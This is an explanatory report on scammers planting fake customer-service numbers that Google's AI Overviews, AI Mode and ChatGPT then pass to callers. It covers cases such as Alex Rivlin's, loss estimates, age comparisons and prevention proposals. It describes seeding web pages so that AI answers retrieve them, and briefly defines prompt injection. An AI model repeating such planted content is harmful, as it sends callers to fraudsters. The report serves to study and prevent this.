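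Attempts to inform people can backfire. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's own explanation of how its AI search works, which says that using high-quality web results greatly reduces hallucinations. The explanation had no average effect on trust in the answers, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. Non-expert users may give more weight to the reassurance about safeguards than to the part about the system's limits.

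Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. The equivalent for phone numbers would be a note beside the number warning that scammers plant fake helplines and that the company's own website is the place to check. This would tell callers what they most need to know, although someone in a hurry could ignore it too.

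### Old habits, hurry and checks that fail

People called the first number they saw long before AI Overviews existed, though AI answers may make the habit more dangerous. Gus Carcione found a fake Amazon helpline through an ordinary Google search, and Colorado's attorney general blamed mistakes like his on hurry, not ignorance of technology. When no AI summary appeared, the people Pew tracked still clicked a search result on only 15% of visits.

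Hurry might also explain why people who know how to check don't do so. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% said that checking AI answers was fully or mostly their responsibility, three times the share who said they check regularly. F-Secure suggests that checking takes deliberate effort and that people under time pressure do what is easier. The survey didn't measure time pressure, but this explanation fits someone standing in an airport better than not knowing that AI makes mistakes does.

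Skipping the check may be reasonable. As an invented example, suppose that one in 2,000 AI-supplied numbers reached a scammer, and that people who called those numbers lost $1,000 on average. Checking every number would save an average of 50 cents per call, and many people would not take a minute to save that much. Nobody knows the real figures, so callers can't judge whether checking is worth a minute, and the possible loss is much larger when the call is to a bank.

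Kaycee Hill's article for Tom's Guide is weak evidence that even experts such as technology journalists fall for fake numbers. According to its headline, Hill was almost scammed by AI Overviews, but the article explains how the scam works and how to avoid it without describing the incident.

Some victims did check the number, but the check failed. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2024) discusses a man who searched Google for a Facebook support number and found one that looked suspicious. He pasted it into Meta's AI chatbot and asked whether it was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot said it was legitimate, so the man called it and reached a scammer. Willison concluded that it "doesn't matter how many disclaimers you add to a chatbot", because users will inevitably misunderstand what it can do.

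In Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, the writer followed the standard advice to do some research before responding to an email, and AI Overviews confirmed the scammer's address as genuine. National Law Review reports a survey in which 72% of AI users said they turn to Google to check an AI answer. Some of them will find another AI answer at the top of the page.

Such checks can achieve little. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, neither people who visited more ordinary websites nor people who consulted more AI sources were significantly more likely to find the right answer. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen questions on which web pages conflict or mislead, but planted phone numbers present the same difficulty.

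## What callers lose, and how much is due to AI

A scammer who answers a wrong number may take the caller's money, collect card or identity details, get control of a phone or computer, or charge an inflated fee for a real service. Even without a scammer, the caller may lose time or fail to reach help in an emergency.

### Six kinds of harm

Callers usually lose money and card details together. A bank may reverse a payment within days, but a criminal can still use a stolen card number or passport copy months later. Losing control of a device may be worse, because anyone who can see the screen can read the codes a bank sends to confirm payments. The fake Swiggy Instamart agent who asked the caller to share a screen may have wanted these codes.

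Inflated fees are harder to spot. Globes reports that the call centres behind the Dark Sourcery numbers sound professional and offer to do what the customer wants, but at prices far above the official ones. Islands' *The Frustrating Reason Not To Trust Google Search Results* describes a traveller who reached such a line while trying to buy a United Airlines business class ticket. The agent issued the ticket but added a $1,750 service charge, disguised on the card bill as a payment to United. The traveller got the money back with help from a consumer group.

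These agents can be convincing because they work with the caller's real booking. According to *Fascinating*, a post on the travel blog One Mile at Time, they ask for a name and confirmation number and pull up the reservation. A caller who ends up with a valid ticket may never find out that the airline would have charged less, so overcharging probably goes unreported more often than outright theft.

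Wrong numbers can also keep people from reaching help. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes how the husband of a Santa Fe Institute researcher kept getting voicemails meant for the Salem police, including reports of an erratic driver on the highway. His number was nowhere else on the internet, so she concluded that Google's AI had made it up. The callers lost no money, but the police may not have heard about the driver in time.

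### Alex Rivlin and Royal Caribbean

The best-documented loss involving an AI answer is Alex Rivlin's, from August 2025. Rivlin runs a real estate company in Las Vegas and needed to book a shuttle to his cruise ship in Venice. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) reports that he couldn't find a phone number in Royal Caribbean's app, although the company says the app shows it. He then searched Google for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa" and called the number that, by his account, an AI Overview highlighted.

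The man who answered knew what the Venice shuttles cost and where they stopped. When Rivlin questioned some fees and gratuities, the man explained them persuasively and offered to waive the shuttle fees. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. He noticed an unfamiliar company name on the charge, but he realised what had happened only when two bogus charges appeared the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

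Retellings differ on what Rivlin lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm from AI, says that he incurred $768 in fraudulent charges. Tech Edition (2025) says that he narrowly avoided being defrauded. The Post's account supports neither version exactly. The $768 is what he agreed to pay. The Post doesn't give the size of the two later charges or make clear whether the reversal also covered the $768. He may have lost no money in the end and had only the trouble of replacing a card and watching for identity theft.

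Rivlin's case is still the strongest because other people checked the number. The Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, found that both Google and ChatGPT gave it as the customer service line of other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. This makes a simple mistake by Rivlin unlikely, though it doesn't prove what was on his screen.

Rivlin, who described himself as "pretty technologically advanced", also doesn't fit the usual picture of a victim who knows nothing about AI. He raised doubts during the call, but the scammer had an answer ready each time.

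### The Southwest answer and other cases

Android Authority reports that a Reddit user searched Google for how to fix a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking and got a scam number in the AI Overview. The user warned that the people on that line try to charge hundreds of dollars for the change. This is one anonymous post about an attempted charge, so it is much weaker evidence of a loss than Rivlin's case. The post still matters because the user got the number without asking for one.

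Other callers lost more but can't say where the number they called came from. The Better Business Bureau (BBB) published a complaint from a person who wanted to cancel a Southwest reservation, "googled Southwest" and got a toll-free number. The agent said that cancelling required an upgrade, and charged $1,797 for each of two tickets and $1,000 for travel insurance, $4,594 in all. In a second BBB complaint, a person buying airline tickets for the first time searched for Southwest's customer service and bought the tickets from an impostor. The charges appeared on the card statement as "Southwes".

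The first complaint could describe an AI Overview, an advert or a search result. The second buyer mentions a website that looked like Southwest's, which suggests an ordinary link.

The same uncertainty affects a much more detailed case. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon tried to change flights for a group of six after Swiss International Air Lines altered their connection. The phone number on their tickets no longer worked. The chat window on the airline's website showed 47 people ahead of her, and after more than an hour she had not moved up the queue. She then searched Google for another number, and somebody answered her call at once.

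The "agent" promised to change the tickets and refund the old ones, and emailed Hannon a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo. Soon after she signed it, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a digital marketplace unconnected to the airline. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and didn't approve it. Couch-Friedman's article is about planted numbers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but it doesn't specify whether either feature gave Hannon the number she dialled, only that Google displayed it.

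Hannon and Rivlin avoided the full loss because they used credit cards. Somebody else may still have paid, since Couch-Friedman writes that banks and card companies sometimes absorb such losses to avoid a long investigation, though they are doing so less often. People who pay with gift cards, as Gus Carcione did, seldom have a bank that can reverse the payment.

### What the complaint figures record

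Official complaint counts are far larger than any collection of cases, but they provide very little information about AI answers. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 47,794 people complained about fake technical or customer support and reported losses of $2.13 billion. The category also includes people whom scammers called first, so those who looked up a number are only part of the total.

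The FBI also tags a complaint as "AI related" if it mentions AI. In the customer support category, 574 complaints had this tag, with $19.5 million in losses. That is about 1.2% of the category's complaints and 0.9% of its losses. But the tag doesn't separate scam phone numbers in AI answers from cloned voices or AI-written scripts, and the bureau's examples are mostly of scammers using AI as a tool. Victims who didn't notice that an AI system had supplied the phone number also wouldn't mention it. The actual number of complaints involving scam numbers from AI answers could therefore be higher or lower than 574.

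The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks people how a scam first reached them. Among 2025 reports with a loss, the top answers were a website or app (31%), social media (28%), a phone call (11%), email (10%) and text messages (7%). Rivlin's case would fit under both "website or app" and "phone call". The FTC later said that people reported losing nearly $1 billion to business impersonators in 2025. It listed search engine results among the ways scammers find victims but gave no figure for them.

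Private complaint schemes have similar categories. The National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) sorts 1,376 complaints by contact methods such as the web, phone and email. The BBB publishes victims' own descriptions, which could mention an AI answer but may be as vague as "I googled Southwest". It is unclear whether British fraud reporting is more informative.

These figures omit most victims. The FTC cites a study of mass-market fraud which found that only 4.8% of the people cheated had reported it to the authorities or to a Better Business Bureau.

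In a follow-up survey for BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026), 28.7% of 2,820 people who had reported scams said the incident had affected their mental health. Anger was the most common emotion, followed by loss of trust. The survey covered all kinds of scams, and people who were badly upset may have been more likely to file a report and answer questions about it, so the figure doesn't show how callers of planted numbers feel.

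The best available evidence on whether an AI answer led to a loss is a first-hand account in which the number was traced, like Rivlin's. First-hand accounts in which the number's source is unclear, such as Hannon's, are weaker, followed by anonymous posts and short complaints. Surveys and official statistics are the weakest evidence on this question, although they are the best evidence that fake customer service is a large and costly crime.

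### One news story, several incidents

Counting entries in AI incident databases to fill this gap can give a false idea of how many people were harmed. The OECD's monitor automatically collects and classifies news reports. In August 2025 it created an entry called *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*. A day later it added *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud*, which combined fake customer service numbers with a different complaint, that news sites were losing visitors.

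Both entries appeared within days of the Post's article on Rivlin and describe the same kind of fraud, so they very likely draw on the same wave of coverage. Incident 1187 in the AI Incident Database rests on the Post's article alone. Counting entries would therefore give three incidents, but they may not include any victim besides the one the Post interviewed.

The OECD's summaries are also AI-generated, and their details need checking. The second entry lists "prompt injection attacks" as the cause, meaning that somebody hides instructions to a model in the text it reads. Scammers don't need to hide instructions to plant phone numbers, because a false claim on an ordinary page is enough.

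### From queries to losses

With no direct count of the losses, the alternative is to multiply the steps that lead to one:

yearly losses = contact queries × share of answers with a planted number × share of users who call × share of callers who pay × loss per payer

If one in a thousand of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews gets a company's number from one each month, that is 30 million numbers a year. If one in a thousand of those numbers is planted, and half of the people who see a planted number call it, people see 30,000 planted numbers and make 15,000 calls to scammers a year. All three rates are assumptions.

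The last two inputs can come from the BBB Institute, although its data covers the United States and Canada and AI Overviews are used in many other countries. Of the travel scam reports it received in 2025, 55.8% included a loss, and the median loss was $580. At those rates, 8,370 people would lose a total of about $4.9 million a year. The 55.8% is probably too high, because people who hang up in time have less reason to file a report.

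The three assumptions matter far more than that. The table changes each one tenfold, except the share who call, which can only double, from half to everyone.

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly losses |
|---|---|
| No change | $4.9 million |
| Ten times as many queries, or ten times the share of planted numbers | $49 million |
| One-tenth of any one of the three | $0.49 million |
| Everyone who sees a planted number calls it | $9.7 million |
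| Queries and planted share ten times higher, and everyone calls | $971 million |
| All three ten times lower | $4,900 |

The result ranges from the loss from one call to a scammer to nearly $1 billion, so the $4.9 million is useless as an estimate. The top of the range is hard to believe because it is about as much as Americans reported losing to all business impersonators in 2025. Such losses are heavily under-reported, though, so the FTC's figure can't rule it out.

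The loss per payer is also uncertain, even though it comes from real reports. The $580 figure is a median, but a total depends on the mean, which a few very large losses can raise. Losses in the FBI's customer support complaints average about $44,700. Replacing $580 with that average, and leaving the rest of the example unchanged, gives a total of $374 million. That is surely too high for airline calls, because the FBI's category includes frauds that emptied people's savings, but the median doesn't reflect the rare caller who does lose that much.

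These are also gross losses, so the example counts Rivlin as a payer even if he got all his money back. It leaves out the hours callers spend cancelling cards and disputing charges.

### How many would have reached a scammer anyway

Even a perfect count of scam calls from AI answers would overstate the harm due to AI, because some of those callers would have found the same scammer in ordinary search results. The extra harm is the difference between two worlds:

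extra scam calls = contact queries × (scam calls per query with AI answers − scam calls per query without them)

In the example, one query in 2,000 leads to a scam call. If ordinary search would have led to a scam call once in 2,500 queries, AI is responsible for only 3,000 of the 15,000 calls and about $1 million of the $4.9 million lost. If ordinary search would have led to scam calls more often than once in 2,000 queries, AI answers have reduced the number of scam calls overall, even though they still led some people to scammers.

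Many of these callers would probably have been caught even without AI search answers. *Your searches on Google for airline customer service* (The Bend Bulletin, 2024) describes its reporter's search for JetBlue's customer support in February 2024, a few months before Google launched AI Overviews widely. Google highlighted an apparent scam number. The article says that panicky travellers had fallen for the scam "over and over", and that "no one knows how often this scam happens". A few months earlier, the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Amplifies BBB Warning About Using Smartphones, Devices to Look Up* (2023) had warned people about letting voice assistants find and dial a number.

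Losses through ordinary search results and adverts can be just as large. *Warning! Airline scammers are posing as fake call centers* describes the case of Laurie Mannino, who called a number from a top Google result to avoid British Airways' long hold times. The scammers talked her into authorising $3,184 to change a ticket to Ireland. The Lufthansa customer who lost more than $12,000 had clicked an advert.

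Scammers also use some of the same methods to reach people through AI answers and ordinary search results. AARP reports that Couch-Friedman found scam rings that break into government websites and create message boards there, which people can see only from search results. AI Overviews draw on the same index as ordinary results, so pages like these can mislead people through either. An AI answer with the airline's correct number could even protect someone who would otherwise have clicked a scammer's advert. Google told the Post that both AI Overviews and web results are effective at directing people to official contact details for common searches.

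Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, told the Post that looking up a company's number would be less risky without AI Overviews, because an overview comes across as the definitive answer. She believes they open up "a new opportunity for scammers". Experiments only partly support her view of how overviews come across, since links make AI answers more convincing but labelling them as AI doesn't. The stronger part of her argument is probably that an overview shows the caller one number, ahead of the company's own website.

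In the Southwest case, the AI Overview supplied a phone number that the user hadn't requested, which suggests another way AI could add to the harm. With ordinary search results, someone who asks how to correct a name would probably look for instructions, and might fix the booking online without calling anybody. If AI systems often supply unrequested numbers, they cause calls that ordinary search would not have, and a comparison limited to searches for phone numbers would miss those calls.

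AI answers also give scammers more places to appear. The scam number Rivlin called also appeared in ChatGPT, so the planted pages could reach people who never opened Google. Many of those people would otherwise have searched Google, though, so how much harm AI added depends on what they would have found there.

An ordinary results page for Rivlin's search might have listed either the scammer's page or Royal Caribbean's first, but nobody has published what it showed that day. Scammers can target a detailed phrase like "24 hours usa" more easily than a company's plain name, and Google's spokesman described such queries as rarer ones that Google was still working on.

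### A study that could decide it

Google could answer most of this with a randomised experiment. For a few weeks, it would hide AI Overviews from half of the people who search for a company's contact details and, to catch cases like the Southwest one, from half of those who ask how to change a booking or get a refund. It would compare how often people with and without AI Overviews tapped a number that investigators had identified as a scammer's. For safety, Google would have to block each scam number as soon as anyone identified it, and count the attempts to call it.

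The experiment would need about 700,000 queries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one scam call in 2,000 queries and one in 2,500, at the usual 5% significance level. A search company handles that many queries easily, but an outside team could hardly check so many phone numbers by hand.

Outsiders could still do a smaller version by running several thousand realistic queries, saving the AI answer and the ordinary results at the same moment, and checking every phone number against the company's own records. If 1% of AI answers and 0.5% of ordinary pages led with a planted number, about 4,700 queries in each group would be enough to detect the difference. They would then need an experiment with people to find out how often each kind of page leads to a call, because a scam number is less dangerous in fifth place on a results page than in the first line of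 an answer.

Complaint forms could supply the missing data on how much money callers lose because of AI answers. The FTC, the FBI and the BBB could ask everyone who called a fake helpline where they found the number, with separate choices for an AI answer, an advert, an ordinary search result and a voice assistant. Some people would misremember or not know the difference, so it would help to ask for a screenshot or the exact search words. Because Rivlin was able to give his search words, others could look into what Google was showing.

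## Whether older adults are harmed more

Complaint forms record a victim's age but seldom where the victim found a phone number. The resulting totals make older people look like the main victims of almost any scam. In October 2026 the FTC told Congress that people aged 60 and over had reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, five times as much as in 2020. But as Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, the FTC's report contains no data on scams that use AI. The report therefore can't show whether older people lose more to wrong numbers in AI answers.

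That claim has four parts:

1. Older adults get more phone numbers from AI search answers.
2. They trust the answers more, or check them less.
3. They are more likely to phone a company at all.
4. They lose more when a scammer answers.

Some parts of the claim that older adults are harmed more could be true and others false. Suppose, as an invented example, that an older person sees half as many AI-supplied numbers as a younger one, is 1.5 times as likely to call each number, and loses twice as much per scam call. The older person then loses 1.5 times as much in a year, but three times as much per number seen. If older people saw only a quarter as many numbers, they would lose less in a year than younger people, though still three times as much per number seen.

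### Use, trust and checking

People can get a phone number from an AI system without choosing to use one. A 75-year-old who has never opened a chatbot may still see an AI Overview when searching for a bank's helpline. Surveys that ask whether people use ChatGPT miss this exposure, and some respondents may not realise that a language model wrote the text above the links. Browsing records like those Pew collected from 900 Americans would measure exposure better, if researchers compared age groups.

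How people word their searches may matter more than whether they think of themselves as AI users. In the test by Xu and colleagues, questions brought up an overview far more often than other searches. If older people tend to type whole questions, they could see more overviews than younger people who type two or three words, even if fewer older people use chatbots.

Differences in trust between age groups would also be hard to interpret. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the people who reported the most trust in chatbots checked the least, so an age group that distrusts AI might check more. But someone wary of AI may still trust a phone number that seems to come from Google.

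Older people seem to be good at spotting some scams. According to the FTC's previous report to Congress (2025), which covers 2024, they reported scams in which they lost no money at a much higher rate than adults under 60. Phone scams made up the largest share of these reports, most often calls from people posing as Medicare, Amazon, a bank or a similar body. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, more willing to report a failed scam, or both. However, suspecting an unexpected call is different from suspecting a number one has just looked up, because the person who looked it up chose the moment and the company, which removes two of the usual warning signs.

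### How often older people lose money, and how much

Older Americans report losing money to fraud less often than younger ones. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) reports the FTC's comparison for 2025. After adjusting for the size of each age group, people aged 60 and over were 14% less likely to report a loss than adults aged 18 to 59. But those who did lose money tended to lose more, with a median loss of about $900. For people aged 80 and over, the median was $2,000, the highest of any age group.

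Most of the $3 billion came from a small number of very large losses. According to Rijo (2026) in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, older adults filed about 123,000 reports of losing money, and the 6% that involved more than $100,000 made up 70% of the total. Investment scams, which seldom involve looking up a helpline, accounted for more than a third of the money lost.

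Two of the FTC's categories are closer to the subject: tech support fraud, in which a scammer pretends to fix a computer or an account, and business impersonation. Older adults were 4.24 times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to tech support fraud. They also reported losing $422 million to business impersonation in 2025, at least 42% of the nearly $1 billion reported by people of all ages, though they make up roughly three in ten American adults. Their real share is probably higher, because many people don't give their age.

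The FBI counts fake technical support and fake customer service as one category. Its figures for 2025 can be compared by age group, and the averages below are losses divided by complaints.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 405 | $2.3 million | $5,700 |
| 20–29 | 3,045 | $45.7 million | $15,000 |
| 30–39 | 4,864 | $119.3 million | $24,500 |
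| 40–49 | 5,182 | $261.3 million | $50,400 |
| 50–59 | 5,512 | $283.5 million | $51,400 |
| 60 and over | 21,333 | $1,040.7 million | $48,800 |

People aged 60 and over filed nearly four times as many complaints as people in their fifties, although their population is only about twice as large. Their average loss was no higher than that of people in their forties or fifties. In investment scams, however, people aged 60 and over lost an average of about $208,000 per complaint, compared with $84,000 for people in their forties.

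The averages may hide a difference because the FBI also counts complaints from people who lost nothing. If older people report more failed scams to the FBI, as they do to the FTC, their average loss per victim could be higher than that of people in their fifties. The median loss for each age group, calculated only from people who lost money, would show whether older victims typically lose more.

BBB (2026) found that, among people who reported scams to it in 2025, those aged 65 and over were the most likely to have lost money. The FTC found instead that older people filed more reports without a loss and fewer with one. The two organisations disagree even about the share of reports that involve a loss, probably because different people report to each. Someone who hangs up on a fake Medicare call may tell the FTC but not BBB. The FTC's comparison is better evidence of how often older people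 lose money, because it adjusts for population and uses 469,597 reports from people aged 60 and over. BBB's figures also suggest that large losses are not limited to older people, since people aged 25 to 34 shared the highest median loss with those aged 65 and over.

### What the customer support figures include

Many victims of fake support call a scammer's number without having searched for it. The FTC describes an older person who saw a computer pop-up in December 2024 with a phone number for the "Microsoft Help Desk". The person who answered claimed that there had been an unauthorised transaction and that the caller's email and phones were no longer secure. The caller wired $49,500 to a scammer's bank account. Another older person called a number in a fake email notice about a Norton security subscription and lost control of an account, from which the scammers wired $50,000. In both cases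 the FBI had the receiving bank freeze the full amount.

These calls count towards the same totals as calls to numbers found online, so the 324% figure can't show that older people are four times as likely to lose money after searching for a helpline. They may see more fake pop-ups, or be more likely to believe them.

The largest losses to impostors also tend to start with the scammer contacting the victim. In the schemes that the FTC describes, the scammer invents an urgent problem and persuades the victim to move their savings to keep them safe. Older adults who lost more than $100,000 to such schemes reported losing a combined $55 million in 2020 and $445 million in 2024. But when someone calls to change a flight, the obvious way for a scammer to take their money is to charge a false fee, and the known airline cases mostly involve hundreds or a few thousand dollars. A caller who thinks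 they have reached their bank is at greater risk, because the scammer can claim that the whole account is in danger.

The FTC notes that these schemes, ironically, exploit older people's vigilance about their money. This applies to searches as well. Gus Carcione, who paid a fake Amazon helpline in gift cards, called because he had noticed an odd charge on his account that a less careful customer might have missed.

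### Marcia Hannon and the Swiggy customer

Only two reported cases seem to link an older person's loss, or near loss, to Google's AI answers, and both links are weak.

Marcia Hannon, who reached a fake Swiss International Air Lines agent, told Couch-Friedman that she was travelling with a group of six "in our 70s and 80s" from Boston to Geneva. The number could have come from an advert or an ordinary search result instead of an AI Overview, but her story otherwise seems to fit the claim.

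Hannon's age also explains little about what happened. She searched Google only after she couldn't get help through the airline's own phone number and chat, and a 30-year-old with five other people's connections to fix might well have done the same. She hung up and reported the fraud as soon as she saw the $4,500 charge, which American Express had refused to approve, so her case is better evidence of how card companies can prevent losses than of how much older people lose.

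The second case involves a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for "Swiggy call centre". Swiggy, the Indian delivery company behind Instamart, has no customer phone line. *Google's AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns*, a Tech Edition article, describes the case in one sentence and doesn't state when it happened or whether the number came from an AI answer. AI answers can't have caused his loss if he searched before Google introduced them in India.

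Tech Edition also asked Google's AI Mode about Swiggy's helpline. According to the answer, Swiggy handles problems mainly in its app, but the answer also listed three phone numbers for customer service. One was misattributed, since it belonged to a Swiggy service for new business partners. The other two weren't in any official directory, and a customer had named one of them in a complaint on a consumer website. This is good evidence that AI Mode gave out bad numbers for Swiggy in 2025, but it can't show what the 65-year-old saw.

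Both stories give the victims' ages, whereas accounts of younger victims often leave age out. Reporters may mention age mainly when it fits the stereotype of an elderly victim, in which case a collection of press cases would overstate the share of victims who are older.

### Savings, isolation and the need to phone

Older people's greater wealth could explain why they suffer the largest losses, especially to investment scams. Novak cites figures showing that baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, compared with 26% for Generation X and 11% for millennials. Wealth is a weaker explanation for a $768 cruise booking, which most people with a credit card could pay. Savings matter more if the scammer gets into a bank account or persuades the caller to empty it.

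Wealth probably doesn't explain all of the high median loss among people aged 80 and over. Part of it may come from who files the report. According to the FTC, someone else filed about 16% of the 2024 reports for people in this group, compared with 2.8% for people in their fifties. The median loss in those reports filed by others was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the whole age group. People are more likely to contact the FTC about a parent's $6,000 loss than about a $50 gift card.

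Isolation could also increase the harm, since someone who lives alone may have nobody nearby to ask whether it is normal to pay a support line in gift cards. It would probably matter more during the call than before it, because few people of any age ask a relative before they look up a phone number. Older adults were 48% more likely than younger people to report losing money to a romance scam, which hints at an effect of isolation, but loneliness is much more central to romance scams than to airline impersonation. Totals by age also don't distinguish older adults who live alone from those with family nearby.

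A simpler explanation is that older people may need to phone companies more often. Someone who doesn't use an airline's app has to change a flight by phone, and a person with several doctors and insurers has more helplines to find. If older people looked up three times as many numbers as younger people and were equally careful, they would reach three times as many scammers. The difference would then come from how companies provide customer service, and teaching older people about AI would not remove it. Researchers could test this by counting scam calls per number looked up instead of per person.

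### Who reports a scam

All of these comparisons depend on people reporting their losses. Because so few do, the FTC estimates that fraud cost older adults between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. According to its previous report, the high estimate assumes that people report only 2% of losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of larger ones. The low estimate assumes that they report every loss of $10,000 or more.

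Differences in how often older and younger victims report fraud would skew a comparison between the age groups. If older victims were twice as likely to report, the 4.24-fold difference in tech support fraud would shrink to 2.12, and older adults' overall chance of losing money would be 57% below that of younger adults, rather than 14% below. Older victims would have to be more than four times as likely to report for the tech support difference to disappear. That seems unlikely, so older people probably do lose money to fake tech support more often.

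The evidence on whether older adults are more likely to report scams is mixed. They file many reports about scams that cost them nothing, which suggests that they report readily. But a study cited by the FTC found that when the agency made its reporting website easier to use, reports increased most among older adults, so the old website may have deterred them more than it deterred younger people. The FTC says older people may instead have been reporting all along without giving their age. Only about 46% of the fraud reports from 2025 include an age.

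### Age compared with AI literacy

Nobody yet knows whether age or AI literacy better predicts harm, because the data on each comes from different people. The FTC and the FBI know the ages of many victims but not how well those victims understood AI. Researchers such as Yazan and colleagues measured AI literacy, but their participants answered quiz questions and did not risk losing money to a scammer.

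The effects of age and low AI literacy could easily be confused. Suppose that 80 of 100 older people have low AI literacy, compared with 40 of 100 younger people. Suppose also that, at any age, half of those with low AI literacy would call a number without checking it, and a fifth of the others would. Then 44 of the older people would call, compared with 32 of the younger people. Age would seem to predict calling even though it had no effect of its own. A warning campaign aimed only at the older group would miss 40 of the 120 people with low AI literacy.

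This example may overstate how much AI literacy helps. Yazan and colleagues found no clear link between self-rated literacy and checking, and Alex Rivlin, who called himself technologically advanced, still dialled the number. Knowing that AI answers can contain planted numbers should help before the call. Once a scammer has answered, knowing how scams work is probably more useful, for example that no real company takes payment in gift cards. An older person may know a great deal about scams even if they know little about language models.

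A fair test would quiz people of all ages on AI and fraud, record how often they normally phone companies, and have them find a company's phone number under time pressure. Some would see a false number planted in an AI answer. Researchers could then compare older and younger people with similar quiz scores and calling habits. If both groups used the false number at similar rates, age would be a stand-in for what people know or how often they call. If an age difference remained, researchers would have reason to look for something else about being older, such as trouble reading small print or a greater willingness to believe a polite voice.

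For now, older age is a reasonable warning sign for very large losses and for fake tech support, where the difference between age groups is too big for reporting alone to explain. But age doesn't explain well why someone calls a wrong number from an AI answer. Treating it as the cause could also give younger people false confidence. People in their forties and fifties who complained to the FBI about fake support had lost about as much on average as those over 60.

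## Who should prevent the harm, and how

Keeping scammers' numbers out of AI search answers protects callers of every age, so most of the debate about prevention is over who should do it. Some people think callers should check numbers themselves. Others would give the job to search companies, the businesses that scammers impersonate, or the security teams of AI firms.

### Asking users to check

Google leaves much of the checking to its users. It recommends running additional searches to confirm a phone number, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*. When Consumer NZ showed Google an AI Overview that had described a scammer's email address as legitimate, a spokesperson replied that most overviews are factual and that "people can easily visit links to learn more".

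According to iDrop News' *FBI Says 'Take a Beat'*, the FBI's "take a beat" campaign advises people to pause when a message demands quick action, to compare any phone number with the one on the back of their bank card or on the provider's website, and to ask friends or family if they are unsure. The FBI aimed this advice at people who receive an urgent text, email or call. iDrop News itself added the warning that AI search results can contain fake numbers.

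It makes some sense to rely on users to check contact details, because no AI system will be right every time and the caller knows best how much is at stake. But users often have no reliable source close at hand. Someone who follows Google's advice and searches again may find the same planted number on another page, or in another AI Overview, and take that as confirmation. The back of a bank card is a better source because a scammer can't change what the bank printed there, but few people carry anything similar for an airline, and the number on Marcia Hannon's Swiss tickets no longer worked.

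Telling people that they are responsible for checking may not change much, since most people in F-Secure's survey already believed this but far fewer checked regularly.

Having callers check each number also takes a lot of time. If people get 30 million company numbers a year from AI Overviews and spend a minute checking each one, that adds up to 500,000 hours. Google could check Lufthansa's number once for everybody who asks. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost, and by that test the caller is a poor choice. Callers also can't turn AI Overviews off, according to The National CIO Review, so people who don't want them have to scroll past them or use another search engine.

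### Withholding the AI answer

In a LinkedIn post quoted by Security Boulevard, Lily Ray, the search specialist at Amsive, says Google shouldn't show AI Overviews when there is a good chance that a wrong answer would be dangerous, and gives business phone numbers as an example. She also thinks overviews shouldn't appear when Google has a more reliable way to answer, such as Google Maps or the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and companies. She argues that people have trusted Google's results for decades, usually with good reason, and that a tiny notice about mistakes won't undo the habit.

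Ray and Mike Blumenthal, the analyst who helped trace Alex Rivlin's scam number, told The Washington Post that Google already holds vetted information about businesses and should take phone numbers only from there, in ordinary search results as well as AI answers.

Google says overviews and web results work well for common searches. If so, hiding the overviews would remove many correct numbers to prevent a few wrong ones, though this matters less if a business listing with the right number replaces the overview. More seriously, customers who get no AI answer still have to find a number, and ordinary results pages also contain planted pages and scam adverts, like the one that deceived the Lufthansa customer. Ray's proposal would help only if the results shown instead led fewer people to call scammers, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

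Google would also have to remove unconfirmed phone numbers from AI answers on every subject, not just answers to searches that mention a phone number. The Reddit user who got a scam number for Southwest had asked how to correct a misspelled name. Chatbots have no results page to fall back on, but they could link to the company's contact page.

### Asking companies to publish clear numbers

Another view is that scammers succeed because real companies are so hard to reach. In 2024, according to Android Central, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, blamed some nonsensical AI Overviews on an "information gap", meaning too little had been written about the subject. A company that hides its helpline creates such a gap, which a scammer can fill. Android Central doubts that this quite explains the scam phone numbers, and it probably doesn't for a famous airline with a public contact page.

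Companies could still do more, such as putting their number in plain text on a public page that Google can index, along with the countries and problems it covers. A company with no phone line, such as Swiggy Instamart, could publish a page saying so, which would give the AI system something accurate to retrieve. Ram Varadarajan, the head of Acalvio, told Security Boulevard that corporate security teams should also defend their brand's "digital identity", monitor for misuse of the brand, and train users to treat every fact from an AI system as unverified.

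A company can only partly protect users by improving its own page, because it can't choose which page the model copies. Royal Caribbean says it puts its number even on invoices, but Rivlin still ended up searching Google, where the scammer's pages were available for an AI Overview to use.

Globes reports that most of the targeted brands' security teams contacted for Dark Sourcery replied that nobody had breached their internal systems, so the problem was neither their responsibility nor within their power to fix. An airline can't edit Google's answers, but it is harder to accept that a company has no responsibility when it leaves a dead number on its tickets.

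### Treating planted numbers as security faults

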